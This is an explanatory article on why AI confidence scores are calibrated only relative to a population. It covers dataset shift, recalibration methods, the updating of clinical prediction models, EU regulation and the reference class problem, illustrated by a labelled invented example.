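# Dataset shift and the population for which an AI confidence score is calibrated

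## What a confidence score claims, and why the claim needs a population

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, that an AI system gives as the probability that its answer is correct. Image classifiers routinely produce these scores, and a language model will give one for almost any question if asked. A doctor might use the score to decide whether to order a second test, and a company might use it to decide which of a chatbot's answers a human should check.

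No single answer can confirm or refute a score of 80%, since the answer is either right or wrong. Testing the score requires collecting many answers that received it and finding what share were right, and that share depends on which answers are collected. Developers usually measure it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Users later ask different questions, or the same kinds of question in different proportions. Dataset shift is a difference between the data on which developers fit or test a model and the data on which people use it. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a self-driving car that learned on the roads of San Francisco and then has to drive in a Boston winter. They add that a model that seems well calibrated in the laboratory is not guaranteed to stay so on data that differ meaningfully from its training data.

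### Calibration

A score is calibrated if, among the cases that receive the score p, a fraction p turn out correct. In symbols, for every value of p,

P(correct | score = p) = p.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration in a way that later work on language models has adopted. If a model is calibrated, about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right, for example. Calibration is different from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its scores don't indicate which answers are wrong.

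For a language model, it also matters which number is used as the score. The model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole text. Alternatively, the user can ask the model to state its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add a third signal, the hedges and refusals that readers take as signs of doubt. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Most users see only the text, so they are likely to act on the stated figure.

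Two statistics recur in the literature. Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups answers into bins of similar scores, takes the gap between average score and observed accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n the total. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome:

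Brier = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²,

where p_i is the score for answer i, and y_i is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better for both. A system can bring its ECE close to zero by giving every answer the overall accuracy of the dataset. The Brier score still registers the failure to tell good answers from bad ones, because it reflects that ability as well as calibration. ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the bins, and authors rarely justify that choice.

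*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading language models to state their confidence and ranked them by Brier score. The most accurate model did not have the best score, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right. Because the Brier score combines calibration with a second quality, a model's rank does not measure calibration alone. Published calibration figures of any kind are also scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models from major developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

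### The distribution inside the definition

The probability in the formula P(correct | score = p) = p has to be taken over some distribution. Guo and colleagues take it over the joint distribution of inputs and correct labels. Their definition therefore assumes a source of cases, some common and some rare, and the formula means that among cases from that source with score p, the system is right a fraction p of the time.

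Authors who work on dataset shift tend to define calibration relative to the distribution the data come from. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, notes that calibration is typically a property with respect to a specific distribution, so a classifier is unlikely to stay well calibrated across different ones. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) formally defines a predictor as calibrated "with respect to a distribution". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call calibration a population-level property.

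"This system is calibrated" is an incomplete statement until someone names the population, meaning the set or distribution of cases on which calibration was measured, including who asks, what they ask and where. Leaving it out does little harm when everyone has the same population in mind, but with a general-purpose assistant they usually don't. Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard for the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, calculates each model's calibration error from the model's own stated confidence on a fixed set of exam questions, which the benchmark's organisers have cut to 2,500. This measurement is properly specified, but it doesn't show how well calibrated the same model's stated confidence would be on questions about tenancy disputes or spreadsheet formulas.

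Even the word "case" is ambiguous, because language models usually generate text with some randomness and may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore separate two targets. Response calibration compares the score with the correctness of the one answer the model gave. Capability calibration compares it with the share of correct answers the model would give if asked the same question many times. In their experiments, the two targets differed widely. Among questions on which the sampled answer was wrong, the share of correct answers over repeated attempts ranged from 0 to 1. A score of 80% may thus refer to a frequency over many questions or over many attempts at one question, and a system can be well calibrated in one sense but not the other. In what follows, each case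 is one question with one answer.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an assistant gives every answer a confidence score of 80%. We treat the counts as true frequencies and ignore sampling error.

The developer tests the assistant on a benchmark of 600 easy questions and 300 hard ones. The assistant correctly answers 540 of the easy questions and 180 of the hard ones, for a total of 720 out of 900, or 80%. On this benchmark it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero.

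Once the assistant is in use, people also ask it 900 questions. They turn to it mostly when they are stuck, so only 300 of the questions are easy and 600 are hard. The assistant is as accurate as before on each kind. It gets 270 of the easy questions and 360 of the hard ones right, for a total of 630 out of 900, or 70%. It still gives every answer a confidence score of 80%, so the ECE is now 10 percentage points.

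The same 900 user questions can also be split by who asked them. People writing in their first language asked 600, and the assistant answered 450 of those correctly (75%). People writing in a language they had learned later asked the other 300, and the assistant answered 180 of those correctly (60%).

| Population | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
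| Benchmark | 540 of 600 (90%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| All users | 270 of 300 (90%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 630 of 900 (70%) |
| First-language users | 230 of 250 (92%) | 220 of 350 (63%) | 450 of 600 (75%) |
| Other users | 40 of 50 (80%) | 140 of 250 (56%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |

Part of the gap between the two groups of users comes from what they ask. Hard questions make up 350 of the 600 from first-language users (58%) and 250 of the 300 from the others (83%). But the assistant also does worse for the others on both kinds of question, by 12 points on easy ones and about 7 on hard ones. A single figure for each group would not separate these two causes.

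A score of 80% was right for the 900 benchmark questions as a whole, but it was 10 points too low for the easy ones and 20 points too high for the hard ones. These errors cancelled because the benchmark had twice as many easy questions as hard ones, and they stopped cancelling when the proportions changed.

### Kinds of dataset shift

Formally, a case consists of features X, which are whatever has been recorded about the input, and a label Y, which in the invented example is whether the answer was right. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) defines dataset shift as any difference between P(X, Y) and Q(X, Y), where P is the source distribution that supplies the training data and Q is the target distribution from which later cases come. Researchers distinguish several kinds of shift by what stays fixed between P and Q.

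Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each label for a given input does not, so P(X) ≠ Q(X) while P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X). The standard example, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also uses, is a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. In the invented example, the move from benchmark to users is a covariate shift if question difficulty is the only recorded feature, because the assistant's chance of being right stays at 90% for easy questions and 60% for hard ones.

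Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the inputs that go with each label keep the same distribution: P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), but P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y). Moreo's example is a classifier that reads lung X-rays and scores the probability that a patient has viral pneumonia, when a pandemic changes how common the disease is. Sick lungs look the same as before, but there are more of them, so a given image should now get a higher score. By Bayes' rule, if the share of sick patients rises from 10% to 50% and nothing else changes, an image that deserved a score of 25% now deserves 75%. The invented assistant's share of right answers fell from 80% to 70%, but this isn't label shift, because the inputs that went with a right answer changed too. Easy questions made up 75% of its right answers on the benchmark and only 43% among users.

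In conditional shift, which many authors call concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same (P(X) = Q(X)), but the correct labels for those inputs change (P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X)). For example, a question about who holds a public office may have a different correct answer after an election, even though its wording is the same.

These categories depend on which features someone has chosen to record. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) formally defines dataset shift relative to a stated set of features. In the invented example, an observer who knows how difficult each question is sees a covariate shift. Another observer of the same assistant and users, who knows only the assistant's score, sees a conditional shift, because the score is "80%" on every case before and after, but the answers are less likely to be right afterward.

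Not every shift damages calibration. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, proved an exact condition for covariate shift. Take all the cases that receive a given score and average their true chances of being right. The observed frequency behind that score carries over from the old population to the new one if, and only if, this average is the same in both. The invented assistant has a single score level, and the average within it moves:

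- Benchmark: (2/3 × 90%) + (1/3 × 60%) = 80%
- Users: (1/3 × 90%) + (2/3 × 60%) = 70%

An assistant that marked easy questions 90% and hard ones 60% would have passed the test. Each score would cover only one kind of question, so changing the mix would not affect its accuracy, and the assistant would be calibrated on both the benchmark and the users. It would still be overconfident for people writing in a later-learned language, by 10 points on easy questions and 4 on hard ones. A finer score protects against the shifts it was designed to handle but can still fail under others.

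### Recalibration

When scores and frequencies differ, a developer can recalibrate the scores after training, using labelled cases from some population to adjust them to match the frequencies there. Three methods are common.

Temperature scaling divides the logits, the raw outputs that the model converts to probabilities in its last step, by a single number T. The developer picks the T that best fits the labelled cases, and a T above 1 spreads the probabilities more evenly over the possible answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that temperature scaling is the only linear method that never changes which answer gets the highest probability. Platt scaling, an older method for two-way classifiers, fits a logistic curve with a slope and an intercept to the raw outputs. Isotonic regression fits a step function that assigns each range of raw scores its observed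 frequency, without ever giving a higher raw score a lower probability.

These adjustments can work very well. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce an image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories. They state that the method assumes the training, validation and test cases all come from the same distribution. They measured the improvement on other pictures from the same collection.

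Developers have a particular reason to recalibrate language models. According to Mattei and Loureiro, these models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, the long first phase in which they learn to predict text, but later reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning before the answer both tend to worsen calibration. To recalibrate the scores, the developer needs a set of labelled cases, which has to be drawn from some population.

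The invented assistant shows how much the result depends on that source. Because it gives only one score, any of the three methods can only replace 80% with another single number. If the developer fits the method on the benchmark, the score stays at 80%. If the developer fits it on the users' questions, the score becomes 70%. For temperature scaling, with each answer either right or wrong, that change requires a T of about 1.64. The mathematics is the same in both cases and doesn't determine which questions to use.

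### The reference class problem

One question in the example is a hard one from a first-language speaker. It resembles the benchmark questions, of which the assistant answers 80% correctly. It also belongs to four groups on which the assistant's accuracy differs. The assistant is right on 70% of all user questions, 60% of hard questions, 75% of questions from first-language speakers and 63% of hard questions from first-language speakers. All five figures are correct frequencies.

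A reference class is the group of cases whose observed frequency serves as the probability for a single case. The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many such classes with different frequencies, and the data alone do not determine which class applies.

The reference class problem is much older than machine learning. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, traces it to John Venn in the nineteenth century and to Hans Reichenbach, who named it. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that no theory of probability meant to guide belief escapes it. Hu disputes the common remark that a calibrated risk score "means the same thing" for people of different races or sexes. Hu replies that a person belongs to many other groups too, and the score may be calibrated in some and miscalibrated in others. We can't demand calibration in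 every group, because for any imperfect system there is a group that consists of exactly the cases it gets wrong. For the invented assistant, that group contains 270 of its users' questions, and the frequency of right answers is zero.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) states that data do not determine the probability of an individual case. It also shows that a modest amount of further data can bring two models that disagree in many places to agree almost everywhere, but it does not offer this result as a way to find the correct probability for anyone. Roth and Tolbert (2025) build on that contrast in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* by separating the problem of one individual probability, which they think statistics cannot solve, from the problem of making predictions about many individuals at once, which they think it can greatly reduce. A confidence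 score raises both problems, because a developer sets scores for thousands of answers and each user reads one of them.

When the developer recalibrates the invented assistant and its label changes from 80% to 70%, we can say either that the old score was mistaken and the new one is more accurate, or that each score is true of a different class of questions. The choice between these descriptions affects what the developer may say about the new number and whether a user whose questions fall in neither class has grounds for complaint.

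There are four competing views about which population a confidence score should be calibrated for. The first is that it should be the population that actually uses the system, which makes the move from 80% to 70% a correction. The second is that it should be the narrowest population with reliable data, so a hard question from a first-language speaker should get a score of 63% if 350 cases are enough data. The third, sceptical view is that no population is privileged, and the developer has replaced one true frequency with another. The fourth is that one score can be calibrated for many populations through multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration on every group in a chosen collection at the same time, even if the groups overlap.

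## The view that the population using the system is the right one

A confidence score is useful because people use it to decide what to do with an answer. If the right population is the one using the system, the score has to match how often the system is right for the people and tasks it serves, and lowering the invented assistant's score from 80% to 70% corrects it.

### The expected-loss argument

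A scoring rule is a penalty for stated probabilities. It is proper if a forecaster who knows the true frequency can expect the lowest penalty by stating it. The Brier score is proper. Take all the cases that receive a score q, and suppose the system is right on a fraction f of them. Their average Brier score is

f(1 − q)² + (1 − f)q² = f(1 − f) + (q − f)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals f. For the assistant's users, f is 0.7, so a score of 80% gives 0.22 and a score of 70% gives 0.21. On the benchmark, f is 0.8, and 80% is better by the same margin, 0.16 against 0.17. The arithmetic alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the users, and the case for them depends on who bears the losses.

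Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs a user £100, while checking an answer first costs £25 and always exposes an error. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the score is below 75%. If the assistant displays 80%, its users check nothing, and 270 wrong answers cost them £27,000. If it displays 70%, they check all 900 answers for £22,500 and save £4,500. For the benchmark questions, displaying 80% would save £4,500, since accepting every answer would cost £18,000 and checking them all £22,500. Nobody would actually save this money, though, because the developer already knows the right answers and nobody acts on the assistant's.

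The gain depends on the stakes. Users should check at either score if checking cost £10, and at neither if it cost £40. For people who act on the score alone, a score that matches their own frequencies never does worse on average than one that doesn't, but it may do no better. A proper scoring rule in effect averages over many such costs, so it reflects the improvement even when a particular user doesn't benefit.

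*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, two models that estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a test on two million British patients, the models were about equally good at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, with NICE Framingham very slightly ahead. But NICE Framingham overestimated the risks, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, doctors following QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while doctors following NICE Framingham would select 206. They would treat the extra men because of estimates that were too high for British patients, even if those estimates might have been accurate for some other group.

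People use benchmarks to make some decisions, such as which of two systems to buy. But the buyer is using the benchmark to guess how each system will perform on the buyer's own cases.

### Targeted validation

Statisticians who work on clinical prediction models have stated this view most fully. Although these models estimate the probability of a medical event and a confidence score estimates the probability that an answer is correct, calibration works the same way for both.

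*Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should decide whom a model is for, where doctors will use it and for what purpose before they look for data to test it on. It also argues that calling a model "valid" or "validated" in general is incorrect, because a model can only be valid for the populations and settings in which someone has assessed it.

Their main example is T-MACS, a model that helps emergency departments judge whether a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. Its developers built and tested it in Manchester. A London hospital that wants to use T-MACS needs a new test on London patients, even though the model has not changed. Researchers have also tested T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand, but those results are useful mainly to hospitals there and offer little evidence about British ones.

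Medical researchers often regard external validation, a test on data from somewhere else, as the gold standard. Sperrin and colleagues think it may be unnecessary if the developers already had plenty of data from the intended population and corrected for overfitting, a model's tendency to fit chance patterns in its training data. In their view, a test on a distant population isn't more rigorous just because the model has never seen those patients.

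*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that validation is never complete, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. It cites a model of deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Overall, about 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted. A single correction factor would therefore have improved predictions at some hospitals and worsened them at others. More careful measurement at a new hospital can also worsen a model's predictions if the developers fitted it to cruder measurements.

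Practice falls well short of this advice. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models that hospitals and clinics had put into use. Of these, 27% had been externally validated and 13% had been updated after their introduction.

### The ladder of updating

If a model is badly calibrated at a new hospital, the hospital can adjust it instead of building another. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 papers of guidance and found broad agreement that researchers should adjust a reasonable existing model before replacing it. The adjustments range from minor to extensive, and those that change more of the model require more local data.

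The lowest step adjusts the intercept. It works on the logit of each probability, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and adds the same constant to all of them:

logit(new score) = a + logit(old score).

An intercept adjustment multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. For the invented assistant, the factor is 0.58, which reduces odds of 4 to 1 (80%) to 7 to 3 (70%). This adjustment is enough when all the scores are too high, or all too low, by a similar amount.

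The next step adjusts the slope as well:

logit(new score) = a + b × logit(old score).

If b is below 1, the old scores were too extreme, and the adjustment brings high and low scores closer together. The adjustment is the same as Platt scaling. As *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* (2017) points out, it leaves patients in the same order of risk, so it can't make the model better at distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

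Refitting goes further and re-estimates the weight of every predictor from local data. Researchers can also add new predictors, such as a blood test that didn't exist when developers built the model.

*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* (2023) applied these steps to a model that estimates a couple's chance of having a baby through IVF. Updating the intercept changed it only from −0.995 to −0.983 and left the predictors' weights unchanged. Adjusting the slope reduced every weight by about a quarter. Refitting changed individual weights in different ways. The original model gave a higher chance to couples treated with ICSI, in which a single sperm is injected into the egg, but this advantage almost disappeared after refitting. Male infertility went from slightly lowering a couple's estimated chance to slightly raising it. Adjusting the intercept or slope could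 not have made these changes, because both methods use the old score as their only input.

More complex adjustments also require estimating more numbers. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017) updated a model that sorts early pregnancies not visible on ultrasound into three outcomes. Adjusting its intercepts required estimating two numbers, adjusting the slopes as well took six, and refitting took eight. The model's developers had used data on 197 women from one London hospital, and the researchers updated it for another London hospital with data on 873. They proposed a statistical test that compares refitting with each simpler option and stops at the first one that fits about as well. Recalibration greatly improved the model, but under this test refitting still fit better than every simpler option.

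A hospital can't safely guess the right adjustment from how common the disease is. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 paper describes a model of coronary artery disease that overestimated risk in Innsbruck, where 44% of patients had the disease, compared with 31% of the patients used to develop the model. From those percentages alone, we might have expected the model to underestimate the risk there.

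Binuya and colleagues found no guidance on how to update deep neural networks. An organisation that rents access to a language model usually can't refit it anyway, but it can adjust the intercept and slope of the confidence scores using only the scores and a record of which answers were right.

### How many local labels it takes

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested recalibration on language models that judge other models' answers by giving a probability that each is correct. They fitted adjustments on one of eight kinds of task, such as school mathematics or summarising conversations, and applied them to another. Platt scaling fitted on the wrong task made the Brier score worse than no adjustment in 34% of transfers. When they fitted it on 16 labelled answers from the right task, it worsened the score in 12%. With temperature scaling, the figures were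 13% and 9%. Labels from the right task made much less difference to temperature scaling because it estimates only one number and so is less able to fit the peculiarities of the wrong task. Most of the judges were small models, and each task had only 40 items. For the one leading commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Platt scaling fitted on other tasks worsened the Brier score by 0.052 on average, and using 16 labels from the right task improved it by the same amount.

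A developer with no labels from users can sometimes make benchmark labels do the work. Under covariate shift, Afrin and Shihab prove, the average loss in the new population equals a weighted average over the old one, where each case's weight is its frequency in the new population divided by its frequency in the old. In the invented example, easy questions make up 2/3 of the benchmark and 1/3 of users' questions, so each easy benchmark question gets a weight of 1/2, and each hard one gets a weight of 2. The weighted number of right answers is

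(540 × 1/2) + (180 × 2) = 630 out of 900,

which is the 70% that users experience. In the experiments on real tasks, however, the weights made no difference. The texts of any two tasks had so little in common that there were hardly any shared cases to weight. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without some assumption about how answers relate to inputs, no method can guarantee calibration in a new population from its unlabelled cases alone.

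Afrin and Shihab found that recalibration improved the judges' Brier scores but raised the average loss from 0.507 to 0.728 when a fixed cut-off of 50% decided which answers to accept, because many scores fell below the cut-off. They conclude that a better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions. The result doesn't contradict the expected-loss argument, because that argument covers only scores calibrated for the population using the system, and they had fitted the recalibration on every task except the one in use.

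### Law and regulation

The EU AI Act adopts part of this view for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring and some regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, Article 10(4) requires the data for such a system to reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends it to be used, as far as the intended purpose demands. Article 10(3) adds that the data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people concerned. Providers have an incentive to use data from the intended setting, because the Act presumes that a system trained and tested on such data meets the requirement in Article 10(4), according to the Commission's *Article 42* page.

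According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, Article 13(3) requires the instructions that providers give to organisations using their systems to state, "when appropriate", how the system performs for the specific groups on which it is to be used. The instructions must also include any applicable information that helps users to interpret the system's output. This might include whether its confidence scores are reliable for them, but neither Article 10 nor Article 13 mentions calibration, and a provider could argue that accuracy figures are enough.

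These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that extended the deadlines came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

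In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a non-binding draft guidance on how manufacturers should manage AI-enabled medical devices from design to maintenance. Its introduction, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, refers to collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly. Yoo (2025) reports in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* that the FDA also issued final guidance in August 2025 on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). In these plans, manufacturers describe future changes to a device in advance so that they don't need a new application for each one. A plan might include periodic recalibration to a hospital's own patients.

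The European rules refer to the provider's intended population, which may differ from the population that actually uses the system. The two are probably similar for a chest pain model in an emergency department, but they can differ greatly for a general-purpose assistant. The expected-loss argument supports calibration only for the population that actually uses the system.

### How well defined is the deployed population?

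Critics can reply that "the deployed population" has no clear boundary. It could mean the patients of one ward, one hospital or a whole country, and it could mean this month's patients or this year's. Each of these groups has its own frequencies, so appealing to the deployed population does not solve the reference class problem.

Sperrin and colleagues' answer is partly empirical. If a model performs similarly across many British hospitals, it matters little which of them we include in the population. If it doesn't, the variation shows where separate adjustments are needed. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* reports that the group behind SCORE2, a model of cardiovascular risk, called for recalibration by region. In the COPD study's own tests, recalibration generally did no harm even in a region where the model hardly needed it, which suggests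 that a slightly wrong boundary between populations need not do much harm.

Doubt about exactly which users to count also doesn't make the benchmark population as good a choice, just as doubt about whether a suburb belongs to London is no reason to include Manchester. In the invented example, the developer could count all users (70%), first-language users (75%) or the others (60%), and each figure is below the benchmark's 80%. The developer can still use benchmark results as evidence about the target population, its users, as the weighting calculation showed.

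The argument is stronger for a hospital than for a general-purpose assistant. A hospital makes thousands of decisions and bears the consequences of all of them, so it makes sense to minimise its average loss. Recalibrating an assistant to all its users minimises their total loss, but each user bears only their own losses.

A second objection is that populations change. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) give the example of EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of death after heart surgery. Researchers followed it through more than 317,000 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 its average estimated risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average estimate had risen to 7.6% while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, although the model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before. As Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge, doctors always use a model on a later population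 than the one it was tested on.

Regular updating can keep the gap small. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021) found that every update schedule tested worked better than not updating, and that simple recalibration did at least as well as refitting, often with much less data. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a kidney injury model that researchers monitored for six years. One retraining and two recalibrations in that time left it better calibrated than the original model, which overestimated risk.

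Updating helps less when the model changes the outcomes. If doctors treat the patients whom a model marks as high-risk, and the treatment works, fewer of those patients will have the event. Recalibrating to the new frequencies would lower their scores, and doctors might then stop treating the people who most need it. The expected-loss argument assumes that outcomes don't depend on the score, which is often false in medicine. This assumption is safer for a confidence score, because an answer is right or wrong whether or not the user checks it. However, people may start to ask different questions once they see where the scores are high.

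The objection about subgroups is harder to answer, because even a model that a hospital has adjusted to its own patients can be calibrated for them as a whole and miscalibrated for some groups of them. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024), a study by researchers at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, checked calibration within groups of patients as well as overall. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) call calibration for every combination of patient characteristics "utopic" and advise against aiming for it. Each setting could have its own model instead, but Sperrin and colleagues warn that a large family of models would be difficult to maintain.

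For the invented assistant, changing the score from 80% to 70% reduces the error from 20 points to 10 for users writing in a later-learned language. But someone who asks only easy questions gets right answers 90% of the time, so the same change increases that person's error from 10 points to 20. The old score was closer only because the benchmark happened to contain more easy questions, so this user has reason to want a separate score for easy questions rather than a return to the benchmark.

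## The view that the narrowest class with reliable data is the right one

A developer who gives easy questions their own confidence score could divide them further by topic, such as law or cooking, and then by who is asking. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed stopping at the narrowest class with reliable data.

### Reichenbach's rule and Salmon's refinement

*On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes Reichenbach's example of a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis. To estimate his chance of dying, we could use the death rate among men of forty or among people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach thought it obvious that we should use "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics". Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, cites the same rule from Reichenbach's 1949 book *The Theory of Probability* and explains that a class becomes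 narrower with each characteristic added to its definition.

The case for narrowing the class is that it makes scores more accurate, as long as the frequencies are known. Giving easy and hard questions separate scores (90% and 60%) lowers the invented assistant's average Brier score among its users from 0.210 to 0.190, and also dividing by the user's language lowers it to 0.189. With true frequencies, dividing further never makes the average Brier score worse. But without a limit, narrowing ends with a class that contains only the case in question, for which there are no statistics.

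Wesley Salmon added a test in 1971 for which divisions are worth making. Suppose A is the class so far and B is the outcome. A further characteristic C is relevant if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

Salmon recommended the broadest homogeneous class, where a class is homogeneous if it can't be divided further in any relevant way. In an example of Salmon's that Buchholz discusses, a 40-year-old American named William Smith wants to know whether he will be alive in 15 years. Smith's heavy smoking should help define his class because it changes the survival rate. His shoe size presumably doesn't change the rate, so including it would only leave fewer men to count. Since nobody can check every characteristic, Salmon distinguished classes that are homogeneous as far as anyone knows from classes that really are.

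Salmon's test and the view that only the system's users count can lead to different classes. The assistant answers 60% of hard questions correctly both on the benchmark and in use. If difficulty is the only characteristic on record, the source of a hard question is irrelevant, and all 900 hard questions, including the 300 from the benchmark, belong in one class.

### Bias and noise

Until now the invented counts have stood for true frequencies. If they are a random sample instead, an observed frequency f from n cases has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of

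√(f(1 − f) / n).

The standard error is 1.5 percentage points for all 900 user questions and 5.7 points for the 50 easy questions from people writing in a later-learned language. But the assistant is right on 80% of those 50 questions, so the 70% figure for all users is 10 points too low for them. Counting both bias and noise, the broad class's figure is typically off by about 10 points for these users, compared with 5.7 for the narrow class's, so narrowing is worthwhile.

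With a tenth of the data, the narrowest class would not be the right one. It would contain five questions and have a standard error of 18 points, while using all 90 questions would give a typical error of 11 points.

Reichenbach did not specify how many cases make statistics reliable, and no fixed number would work, because the number required depends on how much the narrow class differs from the broad one. The developer doesn't know that difference before collecting the data. If the broad frequency is known exactly and the narrow class differs from it by 10 points, as here, the narrow class is the better choice once it has more than 16 cases. Hard questions from first-language speakers differ from hard questions in general by only 3 points (63% against 60%), so the developer would need more than 286 cases.

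### Choosing a class by model selection

In December 1991, officers at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport caught Charles Shonubi carrying 427.7 grams of heroin from Nigeria. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount from all eight. The court first multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, in effect using a class that contained only Shonubi, but that judgment was vacated for lack of "specific evidence". The second estimate used data on 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport in the same period. Buchholz recounts that critics asked why the class should not have been all smugglers at the airport, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, which placed him in another possible class.

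Cheng (2009), in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, proposes to settle such disputes by statistical model selection. The characteristics that define a class become the variables in a model, and the best class is the one whose model has the lowest Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of quantities the model estimates and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed data. A closer fit lowers the AIC, and each extra quantity raises it by 2. Here is the AIC for four ways of dividing the invented assistant's user questions, with all 900 labelled and with a sample of 90 in the same proportions:

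| Division | Frequencies estimated | AIC, 900 questions | AIC, 90 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,101.6 | 112.0 |
| By language | 2 | 1,082.6 | 111.9 |
| By difficulty | 2 | 1,006.7 | 104.3 |
| By both | 4 | 1,002.2 | 107.4 |

With 900 questions, dividing by both characteristics gives the lowest AIC, and a hard question from a first-language speaker gets a score of 63%. With 90, dividing by difficulty alone gives the lowest AIC, and the same question gets 60%. The AIC thus defines "reliable" in a way that takes the amount of data into account.

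Cheng presents the proposal as a framework in which litigants can present and contest statistical evidence. Under it, a lawyer who wanted to defeat an estimate would have to propose another class that Shonubi belonged to and show that it gives a better model, not just point out that such classes exist. But the AIC can only compare ways of dividing data that someone has collected. All 117 smugglers were Nigerians caught at one airport, so no analysis of those data alone could determine whether nationality or airport made a difference.

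### Machine learning as the rule automated

Machine-learning models draw such divisions without anyone listing the classes. A decision tree repeatedly splits the training cases by feature until each group is small, then uses the frequency in each group as the probability for new cases that fall into it. Logistic regression estimates the effect of each feature from all the cases. This gives even small groups fairly stable estimates, but it relies on an assumption about how the effects combine. Among the invented users, writing in a first language multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.9 for easy questions and 1.3 for hard ones, but a regression with a single language effect would apply the same factor to both.

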